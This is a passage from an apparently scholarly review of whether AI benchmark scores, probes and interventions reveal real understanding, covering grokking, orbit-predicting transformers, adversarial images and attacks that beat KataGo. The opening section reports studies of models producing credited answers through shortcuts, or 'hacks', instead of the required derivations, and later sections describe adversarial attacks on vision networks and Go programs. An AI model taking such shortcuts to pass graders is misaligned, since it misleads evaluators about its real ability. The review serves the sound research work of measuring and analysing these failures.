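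Ren and colleagues call all their figures lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it invented. That depends on how common hacks are. If a share $p$ of the solutions are really hacks, a panel with these error rates would report

$$0.612\,p+0.168\,(1-p).$$

The share of solutions the panel would flag is lower than the true share of hacks, $p$, only when $p$ is above about 30%. If 10% of the solutions were hacks, the panel would flag 21%. The error rates can't be the same everywhere, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, and the 300 judged solutions included an unusually large number of suspicious ones.

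Ren and colleagues also corrected for that selection, using an earlier single judge instead of the panel. This raised the estimates for the three strongest models, in physics from about 13% to 22%. But the correction covers wrong answers as well as right ones, so the true figures for credited answers alone could be higher or lower than those in the table.

Another experiment avoids some of these problems by changing what the models do. Ren and colleagues told three models that shortcuts would not count and that they could decline to answer. With the mildest wording, accuracy on hard questions fell from 41.5% to 39.8%, while the share of answers that were correct and used no shortcuts hardly changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%. With the strictest wording, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions, accuracy fell to 33.3%, and the share of correct answers without shortcuts fell to 31.3%.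 That share should have risen if the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing, so they had probably needed the shortcuts, though the strict wording also seems to have made them decline some problems they could solve properly.

Checking the working for errors gives different results from checking whether it shows the required ability. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that Ren and colleagues also used. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false statement. They counted any false step, including ones that the answer may not have depended on. A solution can therefore show the required ability despite an error, and a search that shows none of that ability may be free of errors. When Ren and colleagues tried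 a standard error-checker on correct answers, it flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions and passed 14.7% of the hacks.

### Stated rules and correct definitions

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests whether a solver can infer a rule from examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. Beger and colleagues had models state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. According to Bekmyradov and colleagues' summary of the work, models such as OpenAI's o3 often reached high accuracy while stating rules about shallow patterns in the pixels rather than the intended ideas about, for example, objects or simple geometry.

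A rule about pixels that fits all the examples and gives the right grid is a shortcut only if it fails on other puzzles built on the same idea, which could be tested. A model may also produce the grid in one way and then write a plausible description of a rule it didn't use, so a wrong description is weaker evidence than a wrong grid. The same doubt applies to written solutions, although in mathematics the working must at least support the answer.

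*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) compares how well models define a concept with how well they apply it. The paper argues that a few well-chosen questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, which the questions rule out. A model might misunderstand it in ways that no person would, so correct answers to the same questions would be much weaker evidence of understanding. The researchers asked models to define concepts, such as a rhyme scheme, and then to recognise examples, write their own or edit given ones. Models that had defined a concept correctly often failed at these later tasks.

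The main measure is how often a model fails to apply a concept it has defined correctly. Some of these failures are normal, because defining a rhyme scheme is easier than writing a good line that fits it, for people as well as models. How bad a rate looks also depends on its scale. If 0 means no errors and 1 means guessing between two options, a rate of 0.5 means being right 75% of the time. Showing that a model's misunderstanding is unlike a person's would require measuring the same rate in people who had given the same definitions. The argument about examinations does not depend on the measure, however, and applies to every benchmark that borrows its questions from tests for people.

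### Benchmarks that understate ability

Benchmark scores can also be too low, because some of the official answers are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved one of these correctly would have lost a mark. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found a similar fault in RuleArena Tax, which asks models to apply tax rules. Under the instructions, a certain amount could not fall below zero, but the program that produced the official answers omitted this rule. Adding it changed 27 of the 300 answers.

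Faulty marking can affect a whole field's view of progress. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real faults from open-source software to repair and marks each repair by running tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the 138 problems were not a random sample. A model that repaired every fault correctly could still have lost up to 16 percentage points.

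The same audit found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. This contamination made scores too high, while faulty tests made them too low, and nobody can recover a model's real ability by subtracting one error from the other. Contamination can also hide the faulty tests, because a model that has memorised the original repair may pass a test that rejects other correct ones.

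A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC grid puzzles, requires a model to explore small interactive environments and work out what to do in them. In a hypothetical case, a model might solve 60% of these environments with standard software that treats all companies' models alike, and nearly all of them with software that also manages what the model keeps in view during a long task.

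The lower score, 60%, would be fairer for comparing models. But it would understate what the model can work out, since the same model solves almost everything when it has different software for keeping track of the task. The higher score would measure the model and that software together, and couldn't show how much each contributed.

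## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network that labels a duck in a meadow "landbird" may have no feature that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, or it may have one but give more weight to the background. Its answers may not show which. Suppose a bird feature $b$ is $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, a background feature $g$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". One network uses only the background and has the score $3g$, while another uses both features and has the score $b+3g$. Because $b$ can never outweigh $3g$, the two networks give every photograph the same label, and both are wrong whenever the bird and background don't match.

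Reducing the weight on $g$ would fix the mixed network, but the background-only network would still have to learn about birds. Researchers tell such cases apart by examining the network's intermediate computations.

### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property of the image from these numbers while leaving the network itself unchanged:

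$$\hat b=\operatorname{sign}\big(v\cdot h(x)+c\big).$$

Only $v$ and $c$ are fitted. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information about the property in a form that a linear rule can extract. A probe could recover $b$ perfectly from the mixed network but not from the background-only one. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might itself learn to recognise birds from whatever image information the layer preserves.

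A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature. The mixed network would contain $b$ just as clearly if its score ignored $b$. To test for use, researchers intervene by changing part of the internal activity and recording what happens to the output. In the mixed network, reversing $g$ always reverses the label, while reversing $b$ moves the score by 2 but never changes the label. The result for $b$ therefore depends on whether researchers measure the score or the label.

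In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) gave a clear example of a feature that a network contains but hardly uses. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half, but in training the digit always matched the label. A 20-layer network trained on these images relied on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images where the halves could conflict. Yet a probe of its last convolutional layer identified the garment with high accuracy.

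This worked less well when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. But when the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, the probe did nearly as well on cars and trucks as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so it can be replaced by a probe. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks normally, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set of images in which every group was equally common. They left the other layers unchanged.

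They had reason to expect this to work on Waterbirds, the benchmark that pastes birds onto land or water scenes. They trained networks on versions with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey:

| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
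| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched birds classified birds well once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds photograph was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the mixed network above.

Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on all four main benchmarks. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a negative word such as "no".

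| Benchmark | Worst group: before | Worst group: after | Average: before | Average: after | Worst group: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

The refitted networks did about as well as Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. The exception was MultiNLI, where they were three points behind. Refitting needed group labels only for the validation data. Much of the original networks' error on the small groups therefore came from poorly weighting features they already had.

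But the networks may not have learned those features from the biased training data. The networks for these benchmarks were pretrained on large datasets, and ImageNet, used for the two image benchmarks, includes many kinds of bird. Li and colleagues' Waterbirds network, which wasn't pretrained, did far worse in its worst group. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks trained on digits and garments weren't pretrained either.

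Refitting the last layer did much less to reduce the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ordinary ImageNet network and refitted its last layer on photographs repainted in random styles. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on such images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Most of the difference in shape bias between the two networks therefore lies below the last layer.

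Later studies qualify the claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical images and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. The new layer still weights features that may mix the intended cue with the spurious one.

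Delzer and Bender may have gained little from the method because they had too little data. A balanced set of their training images would contain only eight from each of the four groups, far too few to determine the 512 weights per class in the last layer of an 18-layer network. A failed refit with so few images doesn't show that the features are missing.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have worked out almost the whole computation of one small network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The task used 113 numbers instead of 12, and the network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the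 training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles by trigonometry. On a clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network would turn them into 270 and 150 degrees and add these to get 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

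1. It replaces each number with the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 9 is at $\alpha=270°$, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 is at $\beta=150°$, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=0+0.5=0.5,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=0.87+0=0.87.$$

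3. It compares the total with the angle $\gamma$ of every possible answer:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)=\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma+\sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

The result is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for the answers 1 and 3, and −1 for the answer 8. The network picks the answer with the highest value.

With 113 numbers on the loop, neighbouring answers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by using five circles, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle. All five cosines reach 1 at the right answer but differ elsewhere. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

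The formulas matched the network's activity closely, but a match could still be a successful probe of something the network doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues therefore intervened. The explanation predicts that the network's middle layer passes on its results through just ten directions of activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. They removed those directions, then removed everything else instead:

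| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers, which gives a loss of 4.73. With only the ten directions, it did slightly better than the full network. The ten directions are therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's answers.

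Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could also look for it in earlier versions of the network. It formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Late in that period, a test score would have suggested that the network had only memorised, although the general method was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers act as noise and hamper the general method. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay, the penalty on large weights, had removed most of the memorised part.

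### Why the result is hard to repeat for photographs

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in this network as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. This fairly describes how the network handles its 113 numbers, if we set aside what philosophers require of understanding. But the network has no input for a number outside the loop, so it couldn't apply the principle to a loop of 114.

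The task is also unusually easy to analyse. Researchers can run the network on every possible input and compare its activity with a formula that gives the right answer to each. Neither is possible for recognising cows in photographs. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to solve harder tasks. The mathematics doesn't transfer easily either, since *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

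Even for this task, networks don't all learn the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers add in the way described above, called the "Clock" algorithm, and others use a less familiar method called "Pizza". An explanation of how one network works may therefore not apply to another with the same score.

### Planetary orbits

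In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits accurately also applies Newton's law to new tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems very accurately, with a one-step-ahead squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

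Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learned from a few further examples. They did not look for Newton's law in the network's activity, because a probe may find several descriptions of the data there without showing which one the network uses. In Newton's mechanics, the state of the system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the state as the answer, and trained a copy of the network on each. If the network's knowledge were organised by this state, the copies should have given similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

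A more direct test used gravitational force, which for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a simple predictor with access to the true state.

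Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, they drew all five samples from one network's predictions on the same test set. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search may return a different, poorly fitting formula each time. The experiment shows that the network did not apply Newton's law, but it does not establish that the network applied a different law to each sample.

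The researchers also studied networks trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which every sequence of moves leads to a definite board. These networks almost always produced legal moves. But when the researchers trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept enough information about the board to produce legal moves and lost some of the rest.

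Other Othello results are more favourable to the network. Vafa and colleagues found that training a transformer on games helped it learn whether a board had more black or white pieces, raising its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. They also gave boards random labels and checked whether the transformer treated move sequences alike when they led to the same board, and differently when they did not. Training on games did not improve its scores on either measure. The network must have learned something useful about the board, even if it didn't treat all routes to the same board alike.

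### Objections to the orbit study

One difficulty is that the orbits contain little information about the planet's mass, which appears in the formula but hardly affects a light planet's path around a heavy sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the further training, so that only the distance varied among the remaining answers. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The formula fitted to its predictions was again wrong, with force falling exponentially with distance.

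In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial code, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues probed the learned codes and could recover position only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. They argue that a network without accurate positions can't compute distances, let alone forces. The original network's accurate predictions suggest it had better position information in some other form, a possibility Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

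They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to past positions so that small errors would not build up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for force ($R^2$) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks given a long history of positions seemed to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, as Kepler might have done, while those given only two positions seemed to compute the force, as Newton would have. The networks with the long history predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by test score would have ruled out the one that represented force best.

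The evidence for the Newtonian network comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses force. The task itself also makes the probe's success less surprising. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. Any layer that contains the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore contains the components of the force as a simple weighted sum. Repeating Vafa and colleagues' transfer test on this network would be more convincing than a probe.

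The ellipse is also not a mistake, because all the orbits in the original training data were ellipses and predicting them never required a force. An ellipse-fitting network counts as using a shortcut if the intended task was to learn mechanics, but not if it was to predict orbits. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* raises a related objection to the term "foundation model", which usually means a large model trained on very varied data. This network was trained only on orbits, so its failure is limited evidence about models also trained on physics textbooks.

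### One picture, two networks

Two networks can produce the same output for every possible input and still compute it very differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture.

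One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Its users had arrived at a symmetrical skull without setting out to make one. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of equivalent design, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures looked identical.

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues also changed single weights. In the bred network, this could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one regularity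 in several places, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs others.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two representations can match on all observed data but differ once someone intervenes on them. No additional test image could have distinguished the two skull networks. Their differences would matter only if someone modified them or trained them for something new, such as drawing another face.

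The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent always produces such disorder. The trained network was trained on every pixel of one picture, and its training didn't reward learning about faces in general. The bred network developed through many small changes, with people keeping the results they found interesting. This may have favoured networks in which small changes have orderly effects. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same problem.

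### How far the methods reach in large models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from a language model is behavioural. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and animals. A single mechanism disrupted by certain words would produce the same answers, so telling the two explanations apart requires examining the network's internals. They add that newer models may show fewer such inconsistencies while remaining just as disorganised internally, which would make the hypothesis impossible to test by questioning the model alone.

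Outside researchers often can't look inside the leading models. Vafa and colleagues could not retrain OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Only the distance varied, so the correct rule had one unknown constant. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. These 2025 models could surely state Newton's law, so the result suggests that they didn't recognise when to apply it. It provides little evidence about how the models are organised internally.

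Researchers with access to a network's internals can learn things that a test score doesn't show. A probe can show that a feature is available for a repair such as refitting the last layer, and an intervention can show that a particular answer depends on that feature. A complete account of a mechanism, like the one for modular addition, can explain why the network will answer untested inputs correctly, but no comparable account covers a large model's general abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still names grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely traced how a mechanism forms during training. It notes that they typically analyse the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier versions of the network.

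Partial findings in larger models are also harder to generalise. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), cited by Vafa and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than one algorithm. If a model works this way, disabling its counting of pencils may leave its counting of chickens intact, so researchers would have to test both before concluding that they had found how the model counts.

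## Comparisons with people, and the inference to understanding

Jo and Bengio take the brittleness of networks as evidence that networks lack concepts. Their argument relies on a contrast with people, who still see the panda after an attack has changed a network's answer. Until 2018, hardly anyone had tested whether attacked images affect people. The images do affect people, though far less than they affect networks.

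### Performance and competence

People and networks usually do the same task under different conditions. A network gets exact pixel values, processes them in one pass and has to choose a label from a fixed list. A person sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, can look again, and can say that a picture doesn't show anything in particular. If their answers differ, the cause may be these conditions rather than what each has learned.

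The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines in a 2020 article. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical slips without having lost their grammar. Firestone argued that researchers should put people and machines under similar constraints before inferring a difference in competence. They could, for example, blur a network's input as the eye does or make people choose from the network's list of labels, and experiments on adversarial images have done both.

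### Brief glimpses of attacked photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, could not compute an attack on a human brain, so they relied on transfer. They attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another observer too. They also added a first layer to the networks that reproduced some of the eye's blurring. The perturbation budget was 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. People could see changes of this size, but with enough time they generally still recognised the original object.

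The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. A visible change may simply make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested images with the same change added upside down. The flipped change is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. It altered the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original attacks succeeded against those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

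Most people were less accurate on the attacked images than on either kind of comparison image:

| Classes | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered images | Less accurate than on images with the flipped change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, people had to choose between two answers that were both wrong. For example, they saw an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class the picture had been altered towards more than half the time. Damage to the picture alone would not favour either answer, so the changes must have contained something that people also associate with that class.

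The effect on accuracy was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so probably the same data. Error rates were between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the attack than with the flipped change. When people had unlimited time, they still made errors on 13.5% of attacked cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% for the flipped change. The attack may therefore have worked partly by covering up details that people need.

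People resist these attacks better when they have more time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lack, may correct a first impression. They also consider the possibility that people have equally serious weaknesses that attacks computed on networks don't expose. Nobody can rule this out without a way to compute attacks on the brain itself.

### Guessing a network's wrong answer

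In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) restricted people's answers instead of their time. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 artificial patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it had labelled "bagel". For each pattern, they saw the network's label and one from a different pattern, and had to guess which the network had given it. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

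People could do this by matching colours, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than like most other things. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's own second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". People then tended to prefer the network's first choice for 71% of the patterns, down from 94%. In another version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. This is a weak test, because chance is one match in 48, and if two matches were enough to count, about a quarter of people guessing at random would pass. The network's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10% by chance, which is a more useful figure.

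A 2020 critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. It attributes what agreement there was to educated guesses based on features such as colour, made easier by the short list of answers people could choose from. In five new experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

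Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even if they were forced to choose a label. They point out that this may have little to do with concepts. The change to the picture is too faint for people to see, and sometimes too small for a screen to display, so people have no opportunity to be misled by it. People's robustness to the faintest attacks therefore comes partly from the limits of their eyesight.

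They also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. An image classifier that must always pick a label cannot express this difference, so "bagel" may only mean that the image resembles a bagel more than anything else on the list. That justifies giving a meaningless pattern such a label, but not labelling an ordinary photograph of a panda "gibbon", because "panda" was also on the list.

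### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people respond to image changes as small as those used against networks. In their main experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Their answers changed with the question, and a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain this, because the two versions were the same in both blocks.

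People chose the version the networks favoured only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Across the four perturbation budgets, from 2 to 16, they chose it about 56% of the time. At a budget of 2, they chose it 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The network's departure from chance was about 18 times as large.

The effect is small but informative, because people should have chosen at exactly the chance rate of 50% if the faint patterns were accidents of one network. Changes made with two very different kinds of network both influenced people, and Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same fine statistical patterns in natural images. People chose the images made with an attention-based network over those made with a convolutional one 10 to 13 percentage points more often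 than chance, possibly because the attention-based network's changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

However, a slight preference between two altered images of omelettes is not a misclassification. When people had to name the object in a single attacked image, they made few errors even at a budget of 16. The experiments therefore reduce the apparent difference between people and networks more in what they can detect than in what they conclude from it. People seem to give adversarial patterns very little weight when the rest of the picture clearly shows something else.

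### The frequencies people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found a larger difference between people and networks. They added noise to greyscale photographs in one frequency band at a time and had 14 people and 76 networks sort the photographs into 16 categories. If noise in a band makes recognition fail, the observer must depend on that band. People were sensitive to noise in a band only one octave wide, whose highest frequency is twice its lowest, and they use a similarly narrow band to read letters. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to almost 6, for an adversarially trained network.

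Networks therefore failed under coarse and fine noise that barely affected people. Adversarial training made the networks more like people in their resistance to attack, but it also widened their bands further beyond the human one, so similarity to people can't be measured on a single scale.

The measured width may partly reflect general sensitivity to noise. Subramanian and colleagues gave each band a higher score the less noise was needed to reduce an observer's accuracy to 50%, and a score of zero if even the strongest noise did not do this. They then measured the width of the resulting curve at half its height. Suppose one observer's scores are 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. Another observer with the same preferences, but one step more sensitive to every kind of noise, might score 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The second observer's curve would be three bands wide at half height instead of two. Among the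 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best also had the highest peak sensitivity to noise, so greater overall sensitivity could account for some of the widening.

### What understanding could mean

None of these experiments measures understanding directly, and people who disagree about whether networks understand often mean different things by the word. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the debate about language models and cited a survey in which researchers were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. They suggested that such models might have a different form of understanding from people, who rely on concepts, or internal models of things and situations.

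Understanding can mean performing reliably across relevant changes. A child who understands multiplication in this sense can multiply apples as well as pears, and knows that the answer changes when the numbers do. Understanding can also mean having a correct internal model, in which the parts of a computation correspond to the parts of the problem, as in the network that adds numbers by treating them as angles. In the most demanding sense, it means grasping reasons. Someone who grasps why 6 × 4 equals 4 × 6 can explain it with a rectangle of dots, apply the idea to other numbers, and see why it fails for subtraction.

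Reliable performance and a grasp of the reasons behind it do not always occur together. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably but cannot give a reason for its answers, and a pupil who grasps the reason may still get 47 × 86 wrong. In their 2025 paper on mechanistic indicators of understanding, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish levels of understanding: a model may connect the different appearances of one thing, keep track of facts about the world, or find a principle that ties many facts together. On their account, a model can understand some things in these ways and use shallow rules for others, so the question of whether it understands "language" or "images" as a whole may have no single answer.

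### A weak player that beats KataGo

Researchers can use Go to test these meanings on a system that plays far better than people. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and learned mostly by playing against itself. The rules determine who wins, so nobody can excuse a loss by saying that KataGo used a different but equally good standard.

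In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Their first attacker exploited a technicality to win 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would normally agree to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped the attack completely.

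The next attacker won by capturing stones. It led KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

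The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by exploiting one weakness in its opponent, and people can learn to do the same. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

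### Defences that did not hold

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had already begun using the first, which was to start a small share of its practice games from ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods.

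The first two defences worked well against the attackers KataGo had trained against. For each defence, however, the researchers were able to train a new attacker that won many games:

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
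| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table win by capturing a ring of stones, but the newer ones vary the ring's size or the stones inside it. A person would find these differences slight and the newer attacks no harder to defend against. One other attacker won differently, by getting KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more.

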